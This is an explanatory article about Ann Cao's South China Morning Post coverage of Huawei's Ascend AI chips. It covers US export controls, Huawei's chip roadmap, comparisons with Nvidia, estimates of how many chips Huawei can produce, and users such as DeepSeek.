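# Ann Cao's South China Morning Post reporting on Huawei's Ascend AI chips

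## Who is Ann Cao, and which stories about Ascend chips are hers?

Ann Cao is a Shanghai-based technology reporter for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. *Ann Cao*, the SCMP feed of her stories, lists her beat as technology start-ups and policy in Shanghai and eastern China. In July 2026 she covered Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the sixth time, and wrote about the experience in *Heat, hardware and high stakes at China's biggest World AI Conference* (2026). The conference is annual, so she first covered it in 2021 at the latest.

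Ascend is the family of AI processors that Huawei, the Shenzhen maker of telecoms equipment and phones, designs and sells. Cao has written about it, but only as a small part of her work. Her feed held 50 stories from 15 February to 13 May 2026, 33 under her name alone and 17 shared with colleagues. Two of the 50 mention Huawei in the headline or opening lines, and none mentions Ascend. The others cover subjects such as Alibaba's earnings, memory chips, robotaxis, chipmaking chemicals and the Chinese craze for an AI agent called OpenClaw. Other people wrote most of SCMP's many stories on Ascend, and it is easy to credit her with stories she did not write.

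### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, and running it consists mostly of multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does relatively few such sums at a time, while an accelerator does a great many at once. The Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019, is a convenient example. According to the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, it has 32 cores with 4,096 arithmetic units each, and every unit can multiply and add one pair of 16-bit numbers per tick of a clock that ticks a billion times a second. That comes to about 131 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second at full stretch. With cruder 8-bit numbers each unit manages two steps per tick instead of one. (This is why a speed figure for such a chip means little unless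 the number format comes with it.)

The work falls into two kinds, training and inference. In training, the chips run the model over enormous quantities of data and adjust its parameters a little at a time. Associated Press' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) describes inference as the process in which a trained AI makes predictions or decisions. Training a large model requires many accelerators that constantly exchange results, which explains the interest in linking thousands of them. TechInsights notes that the 910's design can handle both training and inference. Huawei sold it for data centres, alongside a smaller chip, the Ascend 310, for equipment outside them.

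HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, designs the Ascend chips but does not manufacture them. It needs a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and in 2019 it used the world's largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co (TSMC). Huawei wanted its own AI chip to help it win a bigger share of the cloud-computing market. American policy has since given it a much stronger reason, because neither Huawei nor its Chinese customers can count on buying the best accelerators from Nvidia, the American company that leads the field.

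### The American restrictions, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and American companies have needed a licence to supply it since. The Ascend 910 went on sale that August. Li and Meng covered the launch for SCMP in *Huawei unveils new AI chip*, and the article's summary line described the launch as a counter-attack by a company constrained by the blacklisting.

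The blacklisting still allowed foreign foundries to make chips to Huawei's designs. The Commerce Department closed most of that gap in May 2020 with a rule that covered foundries abroad if they used American equipment or software, and it widened the rule in August. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Losing TSMC hurt Ascend more directly than the blacklisting had, because Huawei still had its designs but no longer had a comparable manufacturer to make them. It has since had to rely mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker.

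Those two measures singled out Huawei. The controls of October 2022 applied to all of China and covered both the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Washington then tightened them several times as companies found ways to make less powerful chips for the Chinese market, Fortune (2025) reports. It did so in October 2023, when it also blacklisted 13 Chinese entities, including Biren and Moore Threads, which design graphics processors and compete with Huawei in China. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. The controls made Ascend chips harder to produce, but they also kept Huawei's strongest competitor out of much of the Chinese market.

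Until 13 May 2025, the rules dealt mainly with what China could buy. That day the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would breach US export controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably developed the chips in violation of those controls. On 19 May, Brian Rhoads and Raymond Ma reported for SCMP's Plus service that the phrase no longer appeared in the department's press release, which still warned industry about the risks of using the chips.

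That same month, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, spoke publicly of plans to use Ascend chips in the country, and her office then retracted the remarks. Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. By then David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had cited reports of the speech as a reason for repealing a Biden-era rule that limited exports of American AI chips to much of the world.

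Washington's decisions on Nvidia affect Ascend less directly, but they help set the size of its market. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened accelerator, to comply with the controls and sell in China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In December 2025 Trump allowed exports of the H200, a considerably stronger chip. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend*, an index of stories from the Taiwanese trade publication, includes a 10 December item relaying reports that Huawei's own progress was a major reason for the decision. That account is second-hand and would be risky to rely on.

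Although Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China, Cao reported on 26 February 2026 that the company had yet to earn any revenue from the chip there and did not know whether it would be able to sell any. On 28 August, DIGITIMES was still reporting a gap in H200 supply that Chinese chips could not fully close.

At the start of April 2026, the Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the Match Act, a bill to align allies such as the Netherlands and Japan with the United States on chipmaking equipment. Cao also covered this bill. In November 2026, according to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, meaning its use over a network by people who do not have the hardware.

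### The bylines

The South China Morning Post's *HiSilicon* feed, which covers Huawei's chip-design arm, has five stories with Cao's byline from between July and September 2025. One is about a phone launch in Dubai and is unrelated to AI chips. Her own feed adds two stories on computing clusters from the spring of 2026. In June she wrote about custom-made AI chips in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* (2026), and in July about the start-up Dongfang Suanxin in *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (2026). Including the conference piece, nine of her stories are about Ascend or related subjects.

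| Date | Subject | Byline | Place of Ascend in the headline, summary or keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Aug 2025 | HiSilicon's account on Douyin, the Chinese TikTok | Sole | Passing mention |
| 22 Aug 2025 | Who might supply new AI chips to DeepSeek | Sole | Not named; Huawei is one of several candidates |
| 12 Sep 2025 | A new head for HiSilicon | Sole | Not named |
| 20 Sep 2025 | Huawei's three-year road map for Ascend | Joint: Wency Chen, Ann Cao | Subject |
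| 8 Apr 2026 | Computing clusters at Alibaba and Huawei | Joint: Iris Deng, Ann Cao | Not named; Huawei is |
| 5 May 2026 | China's 10,000-card clusters | Sole | Not named; Huawei is |
| 1 Jun 2026 | Custom AI chips in China | Sole (Cao) | Not named; Huawei is a keyword |
| 5 Jul 2026 | Dongfang Suanxin | Sole (Cao) | Not named; Huawei is a keyword |
| 22 Jul 2026 | The World AI Conference | Sole (Cao) | Not named; Huawei and its Atlas supernode are keywords |

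On a strict reading, the table has two Ascend stories. The one from 21 August 2025 mentions the chips in passing. The one from 20 September is the only story of the nine with Ascend as its declared subject, and Cao shares the byline with Wency Chen, whose name comes first. A joint byline does not show who did which interviews or wrote which paragraphs, so nobody outside the paper can tell which parts are Cao's. The stories she signed alone cover Huawei's chips indirectly, through the unit that designs them, a possible customer, the clusters, or a rival.

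Cao's colleagues wrote SCMP's best-known stories on Ascend. Che Pan wrote the 2024 story about samples of the Ascend 910C. Chen alone wrote *Trump's new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei's secretive Ascend AI chips* in May 2025, after the Commerce Department issued its guidance. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei Technologies* feed has four stories from March 2026 on Ascend or machines built from it, none by Cao. Iris Deng wrote three (2, 19 and 20 March) and Eunice Xu wrote the fourth (31 March). Patrick (2026) wrote the June story about possible sales in Latin America, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

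Geography probably explains a fair amount of this. Deng's beat is Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. She lives there and covers Huawei among other companies, according to Goldthread's *Iris Deng*. Cao covers Shanghai and the east, where HiSilicon has a division. But geography can't be the whole explanation, because Wency Chen filed the May 2025 story from Shanghai as well. The paper's reporters evidently also cover Huawei news from outside their own areas.

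The nine stories are unlikely to be all that Cao has written near the subject. They run from August 2025 to July 2026, but she has been reporting on the Shanghai conference since 2021 or earlier. Items in the HiSilicon feed up to March 2024 carry no author's name, so an early story of hers could be among them. Stories from the autumn and winter of 2025 could also be missing, because her own feed, as it stood in May 2026, went back only to the middle of February. A story from those months would turn up only if the paper had also filed it under HiSilicon.

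Mentions in the right-hand column of the table are based on the headline and first few sentences of each story, as carried in SCMP's feeds, and, for the three summer stories, also on the paper's keywords. Ascend may well come up further down in stories that the table leaves out. Two obvious candidates are Cao's 11 April 2026 story on DeepSeek's hiring, whose headline refers to questions over the company's chip strategy, and her 11 May story with Ji Siqi on the choice facing Trump over chip controls.

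The most awkward gap in the table is the months after July 2026. On 17 September, Huawei introduced the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, its newest AI computing cluster, at its annual conference in Shanghai, as the Associated Press reported from the event. Cao might have covered such a large Huawei launch in her own city, and the lack of a byline from that week in the table is not evidence that she didn't.

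## How do the chips compare with Nvidia's, and can Huawei make enough of them?

On 18 September 2025, Huawei set out its plans for three years of Ascend chips at its annual conference in Shanghai. Wency Chen and Cao reported on the road map two days later. The analysts they quoted thought the plan had given new momentum to China's drive for technological self-sufficiency. One of them, Kevin Xu, founder of the American investment firm Interconnected Capital, said the disclosure was "educating the market about what's ahead" and signalled that Huawei could match Nvidia's multi-year road map. He was comparing the companies' schedules, and his remark would hold even if Huawei's chips were far slower than Nvidia's. The story's opening, in the South China Morning Post feed, is favourable to Huawei, but news analyses often put reservations further down.

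SCMP's news story from the day of the announcement, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China*, includes the figures and some doubts. The reprint has no byline, so nothing shows that Cao wrote it. In it, Paul Triolo, a partner at the Washington consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, recommended "a healthy dose of scepticism" about the road map because manufacturing at scale is uncertain. He said Huawei's dependence on SMIC could be a weak point, but thought that if any company could get close to Western hardware, it was Huawei. His worry about production has held up well, although memory has so far limited output more than SMIC has.

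### From the 910B to the 970

Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, promised a new chip every year, each with double the computing power of the last, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. The release dates below come from Zhang and Jia's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). Most of the specifications come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which published a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia in 2026. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and BF16, FP8 and FP4 are formats that store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits respectively.

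| Chip | Date as of September 2025 | What has happened since | Speed and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | Already in use | The 910C took over as the flagship | 64 GB |
| 910C | On sale since early 2025 | Huawei's main AI chip until the 950 | 0.78 petaflops (BF16); 128 GB at 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | In mass production that quarter | 1 petaflop (FP8); 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | Huawei Cloud planned to offer it from August 2026 | 1 petaflop (FP8); 144 GB at 4 TB/s |
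| 960 | Late 2027 | Now two chips, due in the first and third quarters of 2027 | About 2 petaflops (FP8) |
| 970 | Late 2028 | Still due in 2028 | 14.4 TB/s |

Huawei's 910B and 910C were designed in China but rely mostly on foreign-made silicon and memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, reported that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained silicon from TSMC. Huawei got around the American ban by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from South Korea. The 910C's record is therefore weak evidence of SMIC's manufacturing ability.

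The 950 generation is a better test because Epoch AI expects SMIC to make much more of it, and the promise of doubling doesn't hold for it. Huawei built the 910C from two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 has two of about 400. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that the 950 scores below the 910C on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number so that chips rated in different formats can be compared. The 910C gets 0.78 × 16, or about 12.5, and the 950 gets 1 × 8, or 8. McGuire reads the drop as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling. The 950 should still be somewhat faster in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support natively.

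The two versions of the 950 share their compute dies and differ in memory. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which is heavy on arithmetic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, and for every piece the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory does less harm. Epoch AI suspects that the memory in the 950PR is not HBM at all but something closer to the cheaper kind in phones and laptops. It infers this from the low bandwidth and from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM. (Eric Xu had said in 2025 that Huawei would put its own HBM in these chips.)

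In June 2026, WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported that the 950DT would reach Huawei Cloud a few months earlier than originally planned. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that by 17 September Huawei had announced that supernodes built from the 950 were in commercial use. A supernode, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD in English, is a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work as one machine. Huawei had promised one with 8,192 of the 950DT chips by the end of 2026. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reported that the machine Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024.

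Huawei also moved the 960 series forward at its September 2026 conference. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026) reported that David Wang, now the rotating chairman, announced the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third. The 2025 road map had scheduled the whole series for the fourth quarter of 2027, so the 960DT is now planned for three quarters earlier and the 960PR for one quarter earlier, though neither has launched yet.

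The 960 supernode is now about a quarter of the size Huawei described in 2025. That version had up to 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. The version Huawei introduced in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and 8 exaflops at FP8. If the older figure is also for FP8, the speed per chip is almost unchanged, at 1.94 petaflops then and 1.95 now. The chip should also arrive sooner than previously planned.

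财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a Chinese account of Wang's speech, reports that the 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each again with double the computing power. Better manufacturing will supply little of that gain. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and to fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into a given area for the 970. Huawei will have to get most of the gain from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which make production harder.

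### How a system can win while its chips lose

Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 supernode links 384 of its 910C chips and delivers 300 petaflops at BF16, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's total at "almost double" Nvidia's in the same format. By their figures, CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72 and uses 2.5 times as much energy per calculation, so it must do 4.1 ÷ 2.5 = 1.64 times as many calculations per second. That puts the NVL72 at about 183 petaflops.

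| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Total petaflops (BF16) | 300 | about 183 | 1.64 |
| Petaflops per chip | 0.78 | about 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Power | – | – | 4.1 |

Each Ascend chip has about 0.31 times the computing power of a Blackwell, but CloudMatrix has about 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's system, so its total computing power is about 1.64 times as high. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

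CloudMatrix fills 16 racks and the NVL72 fills one, so the comparison doesn't show that Huawei has the better technology. A customer free to buy from Nvidia could get about 366 petaflops from two NVL72s, which have 144 chips between them and use half the power of a CloudMatrix.

Huawei's system does have an advantage over two separate Nvidia racks, though, because it works as one large machine. By Epoch AI's figures, an Nvidia chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack but only 100 to chips outside it. In CloudMatrix, every chip can send about 400 to any of the other 383. A job that needs 200 chips therefore gets much faster links on Huawei's system, while a job that fits on 72 chips is better off with Nvidia.

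Huawei (2025) went further, calling its next two SuperPoDs the most powerful in the world and saying that, based on its rivals' published plans, they would remain so "for years to come". This may well be right for the total computing power of a single linked machine. But the links get weaker as the machine grows. Epoch AI describes the 8,192-chip design as a hierarchy, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group, and eight groups joined by a further layer of switches. Distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to tell how badly. In September 2026 it presented a simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster. According to 财经网, the cluster used 2.75 times as much of its chips' theoretical speed when built from supernodes of about 4,000 chips as when built from ordinary eight-chip servers. That supports using supernodes in general, but an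 eight-chip server is much easier to outperform than an NVL72.

Patel and colleagues don't think power consumption is a serious obstacle, because China has been adding generating capacity very fast. They think China is short of silicon. If they're right, the supernode is an awkward solution, because it doesn't save any. One CloudMatrix has 384 chips, each with two dies and eight stacks of HBM, so it needs 768 dies and 3,072 stacks.

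### How much computing power does Huawei produce?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Each version of Huawei's chip needs a particular kind of memory, so Epoch works out how many chips each source of memory could equip. It counts 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses phone-type memory, based on a press report of Huawei's plans. Stockpiled and smuggled Korean HBM is enough for 430,000 of the 910C. Chinese-made HBM is enough for 240,000 of the 950DT, and newly smuggled HBM for another 80,000. That makes 1.5 million chips, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia.

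Epoch AI then converts everything into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. The H100 runs at 1,979 teraflops in FP8 (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop) and at 989 with 16-bit numbers. A 950, at about 1,000 teraflops in FP8, therefore counts as roughly half an H100. A 910C, at 781 teraflops in BF16, counts as 0.79. The rest is easy to check:

- 1,070,000 chips of the 950 type × 0.505 ≈ 540,000
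- 430,000 of the 910C × 0.79 ≈ 340,000

Huawei's chips together provide the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or 3.8 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia's chips provide. Epoch AI's uncertainty range extends up to 6 per cent.

The weakest input is the quantity smuggled, which Epoch AI infers from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls highly speculative. The conversion also uses specified speeds, which probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its specifications imply 79 per cent. On the other hand, Ascend looks worst on arithmetic speed. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, and if it costs half as much, as Epoch AI guesses, the two offer the same bandwidth per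 dollar. That matters for producing answers, where memory is often the limit.

Other estimates for 2025 alone range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips for all of China to Epoch AI's 800,000 for Huawei. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. At two dies per chip, that is 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's total.

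McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he considered far too generous, its share would be 4 per cent and then 2 per cent, because Nvidia's output was growing faster. He was arguing against selling the H200 to China, so he had reason to play Huawei down, but these production figures favour Huawei. However, he assumed that Huawei would make only the 950 in 2027, which the new date for the 960 makes doubtful. If all four million chips were 960s, which are twice as fast, the share would still be only about 4 per cent.

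Huawei can point to its shipments. Wang said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, up from the 300 or so that Eric Xu had reported a year earlier. TechNode and 财经网 identify these as 910C machines, while 董 says they are 950 machines. The 910C is more likely, since 财经网's account follows the speech closely. If every supernode were a full CloudMatrix, they would hold about 384,000 chips, a large installed base but comfortably within Epoch AI's production estimates. Huawei has stronger evidence on how well its systems use their chips. Better use could narrow the gap in practice, but it would have to improve about 25-fold to close it.

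### Memory and SMIC

At the September conference, Huawei made what Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, called a "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". Three of Cao's stories from spring 2026 cover the suppliers and rules behind the shortage, though none mentions Ascend in its headline or opening lines.

HBM is the more immediate limit. Thousands of fine connections link it to the processor, and without them a fast processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks before the American ban of December 2024 took effect, which Patel and colleagues calculate is enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, began the year producing very little HBM.

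McGuire relays an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips, but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of HBM.

On 30 April 2026 Cao reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were warning of a long and severe memory shortage. Samsung's rate of filling orders had fallen to a "record low", and worried customers were already booking capacity for 2027. Huawei could not legally buy Korean HBM even when it was plentiful, but the shortage probably makes smuggled memory more expensive. It also hurts Nvidia, which is cutting the memory in its next flagship chip, according to Epoch AI. How fast CXMT can expand matters more for Huawei. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT will go from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, it puts Huawei at only about 1 per cent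 of Nvidia's computing power in 2028 if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone. By then Huawei's slower chips will be a bigger disadvantage than they are now, because Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing out of every gigabyte.

SMIC is the other limit, because it can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC has to use older machines and pattern the same layer several times to get fine enough lines, which is slow and introduces more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

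Defects also explain why Huawei accepted smaller dies in the 950. They occur more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to have one. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. With the same density of defects, about 18 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with about 35 per cent of dies the size of the 950's. SMIC's real figures may be quite different.

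Of the three stories, Cao's 27 March report on SMIC's action plan for 2026 concerns Huawei's manufacturer most directly. The plan, released with SMIC's annual report, committed the company to "optimising existing stock and digging for new increments", which is too vague to show how many Ascend chips it might make. Growth at SMIC also doesn't necessarily mean more Ascend chips, because much of China's expansion is in older kinds of chip. In May, Cao reported that SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, had called for the industry to concentrate on those older kinds instead of chasing the most advanced processes.

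The Match Act would affect Ascend through SMIC's equipment, and analysts cited in Cao's 8 April story about the bill saw it as a fresh escalation. Patel and colleagues had argued a year earlier that SMIC could greatly increase its Ascend output unless governments imposed effective controls on tools, servicing and chemicals such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. The bill addresses the tools. Photoresist became scarce because the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut supplies of a raw material for it across Asia, Cao and Iris Deng reported on 23 April.

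Huawei is looking for ways around the missing machines. It has applied for patents on quadruple patterning, a version of the repeated patterning that SMIC already does, but Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) says it is unclear whether this unusual route can produce leading-edge chips. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Phone chips will get it first because they are small and run cool. Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030, two years after Nvidia's stacked chips are due.

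## Who uses the chips, and does she present Huawei as China's main alternative to Nvidia?

Huawei makes a family of AI models called Pangu, but it has no leading AI lab of its own to show what Ascend chips can do. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that Huawei therefore needs DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up whose cheap chatbot matched American rivals in early 2025. DeepSeek has the models but can't buy the computing power it needs. Cao has covered this relationship mostly from DeepSeek's side.

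### DeepSeek's chips

In August 2025 Cao treated Huawei as one of several companies that might supply DeepSeek. On 11 April 2026 she reported that DeepSeek was recruiting server maintenance engineers and delivery managers in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, the first on-site roles it had publicly advertised. The job postings are good evidence of the hiring, and Cao reasonably inferred from them that DeepSeek might be expanding its data centres before releasing its V4 model. But the hiring doesn't show whose chips those data centres would use, and her headline left that open with "questions swirl over chip strategy". *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026), published by TechCentral.ie the day before, described the same uncertainty over whether DeepSeek had chosen American or Chinese chips.

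Other reporters had gone further by relying on unnamed sources. On 2 March TechNode (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had worked with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to optimise V4 for their hardware. The report also said V4 would come out that week, but it was not released until late April. Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that V4 would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of them in preparation.

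Running a finished model, known as inference, is the easiest of the jobs DeepSeek might give Ascend. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns language from enormous amounts of text, and in post-training, developers refine it to follow instructions, obey safety rules and carry out particular tasks. A chip that can handle inference may still be poor at either stage. When V4 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model. That is probably too strong, because later reports treat full training on Ascend as something DeepSeek has yet to do.

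In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Cao's colleague Coco Feng (2026) reported the first step beyond inference, in which a research team completed post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters instead of taking the common shortcut of adjusting a small fraction.

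Training is harder than inference, partly because it takes more memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 3.2 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 25 of the 910C chips. A common training method also stores corrections and running averages for every parameter, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. That makes 25.6 terabytes, or 200 chips, before counting intermediate results. The chips also have to exchange their corrections at every step, so slow or unreliable links delay the whole cluster.

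Feng's source was a social media post from the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in a local company's success. The team consisted of Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions. DeepSeek, which publishes its models for others to download and modify, was not on the team, so the project is evidence about Huawei's chips but not about what DeepSeek does in its own data centres.

DeepSeek's commitment to Huawei chips became clearer in the autumn. On 22 September DIGITIMES reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors he aimed to rely on them for training. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software tools, including DeepGEMM, which multiplies large grids of numbers; DeepEP, which moves data between chips; and TileLang, a language for writing kernels, the small programs that run on an accelerator. Developers have traditionally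 written kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving them to another company's chip takes a lot of skilled work. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report on Huawei's claims, HiSilicon considers software, not hardware, to have been the main obstacle to Ascend.

Shan and Patel, who ran their own tests on a 950PR, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. The release is the best public evidence that DeepSeek is serious about Ascend, because DeepSeek's engineers had to do the work and anyone can inspect the result. But it doesn't show that anyone has pre-trained a leading model on the chips. On 4 November DIGITIMES reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next model, V5, on the Ascend 950 in 2027.

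Huawei's own timetable is consistent with this. Eric Xu told journalists on 17 September that the 950PR was mainly for inference. Supernodes with the 950DT, which Huawei intends for training, were still being tested and would not be available in large numbers until the end of 2026 or early 2027. In LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a reprint of the company's press release, HiSilicon's chief scientist, Liao Heng, also explains why Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. He expected six or seven Chinese labs to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and said they would need machines of about that size.

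There may not be enough chips for that. Epoch AI estimates 2026 production of the 950DT at 320,000 chips, so a single cluster of 256,000 would use 80 per cent of the year's output. DeepSeek could train V5 on far fewer, but seven labs can't all have what Liao described unless production grows several times over.

### The 10,000-card clusters

Most Ascend users are less famous than DeepSeek, and many rent time on clusters built by cities and state telecoms companies. On 8 April 2026 Iris Deng and Cao reported that Alibaba had deployed a 10,000-card cluster with China Telecom in Shaoguan, Guangdong province. The cluster uses Zhenwu chips from T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor arm. Deng and Cao also wrote that Huawei was deploying massive clusters, but their story was mainly about Alibaba's announcement. NDTV's *China Steps Up AI Race As Alibaba Unveils 10,000-Card Computing Cluster* repeated the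 story and credited SCMP, so it is not independent confirmation.

The best-documented Huawei cluster is in Shenzhen. Eunice Xu reported in the South China Morning Post on 31 March that it had 11,000 petaflops of computing capacity and was the country's first 10,000-card cluster built with the 910C. DIGITIMES put the number of chips at roughly 14,000. That works out to 0.79 petaflops per chip, almost exactly the 910C's specified speed with 16-bit numbers. The two reports therefore agree, but the 11,000 petaflops must be the sum of the chips' specifications, not a measurement of the cluster's actual performance.

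Customers had taken up all of the cluster's first phase, and nearly 50 companies, universities and research institutes had signed up for the second. DIGITIMES reports an overall utilisation rate of 92 per cent. That is probably the share of the cluster in use, since no large cluster reaches 92 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. This is good evidence of demand for Ascend, at least in a city where the local government is promoting it.

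Cao's story of 5 May, under her name alone, described "an arms race among cities and technology companies" to build such clusters. tech360.tv's *China Races to Build Massive AI Computing Clusters* appears to be a rewrite of it. The Singaporean site credits SCMP and says it uses AI to prepare its articles, so its details need some caution. (It has China Mobile "set to launch" a centre in Harbin in late 2024, in an article about the spring of 2026.)

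In the rewrite, the brokerage Orient Securities puts Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads in the first tier of suppliers for large clusters. Charlie Zheng, chief economist of Samoyed Cloud Technology Group, expects government, finance and state-owned companies to adopt the clusters first because they have large budgets and want to keep control of their data. ByteDance and Alibaba are building clusters for their own use. The largest cluster in the article is from Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker, rather than Huawei. It has 60,000 cards and was built in Zhengzhou for scientific work.

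The announcements confirm that the clusters exist and roughly how many cards they have, but they are much weaker evidence of a self-sufficient industry, because "domestic" in these stories generally refers to the chip's design. Most of the 910C's silicon and memory has come from abroad. A card count is also a poor guide to capacity. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute*, a comparison of the systems on show at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, warns against ranking companies by card count because some report cards per rack, some cards per cluster and others total deliveries.

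### One champion or several?

In her 2026 stories, Cao usually names Huawei alongside other companies, and she doesn't call it China's main alternative to Nvidia in the headlines or opening lines.

| Date (2026) | Byline | Companies | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Feb | Cao | Hygon, Sugon | "two stalwarts of China's tech self-reliance efforts" |
| 30 Mar | Ben Jiang, Cao | Biren, Iluvatar CoreX | "seen as potential alternatives to Nvidia" |
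| 8 Apr | Iris Deng, Cao | Alibaba, Huawei | "tech giants" |
| 5 May | Cao | Huawei, Alibaba, makers of graphics processors | "domestic champions" |
| 1 Jun | Cao | Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads | "major domestic players" |
| 13 Jun | Cao, Iris Deng | Huawei | "battle for survival" |
| July | Cao, Wency Chen | Huawei, Biren and others | "domestic chipmakers" |

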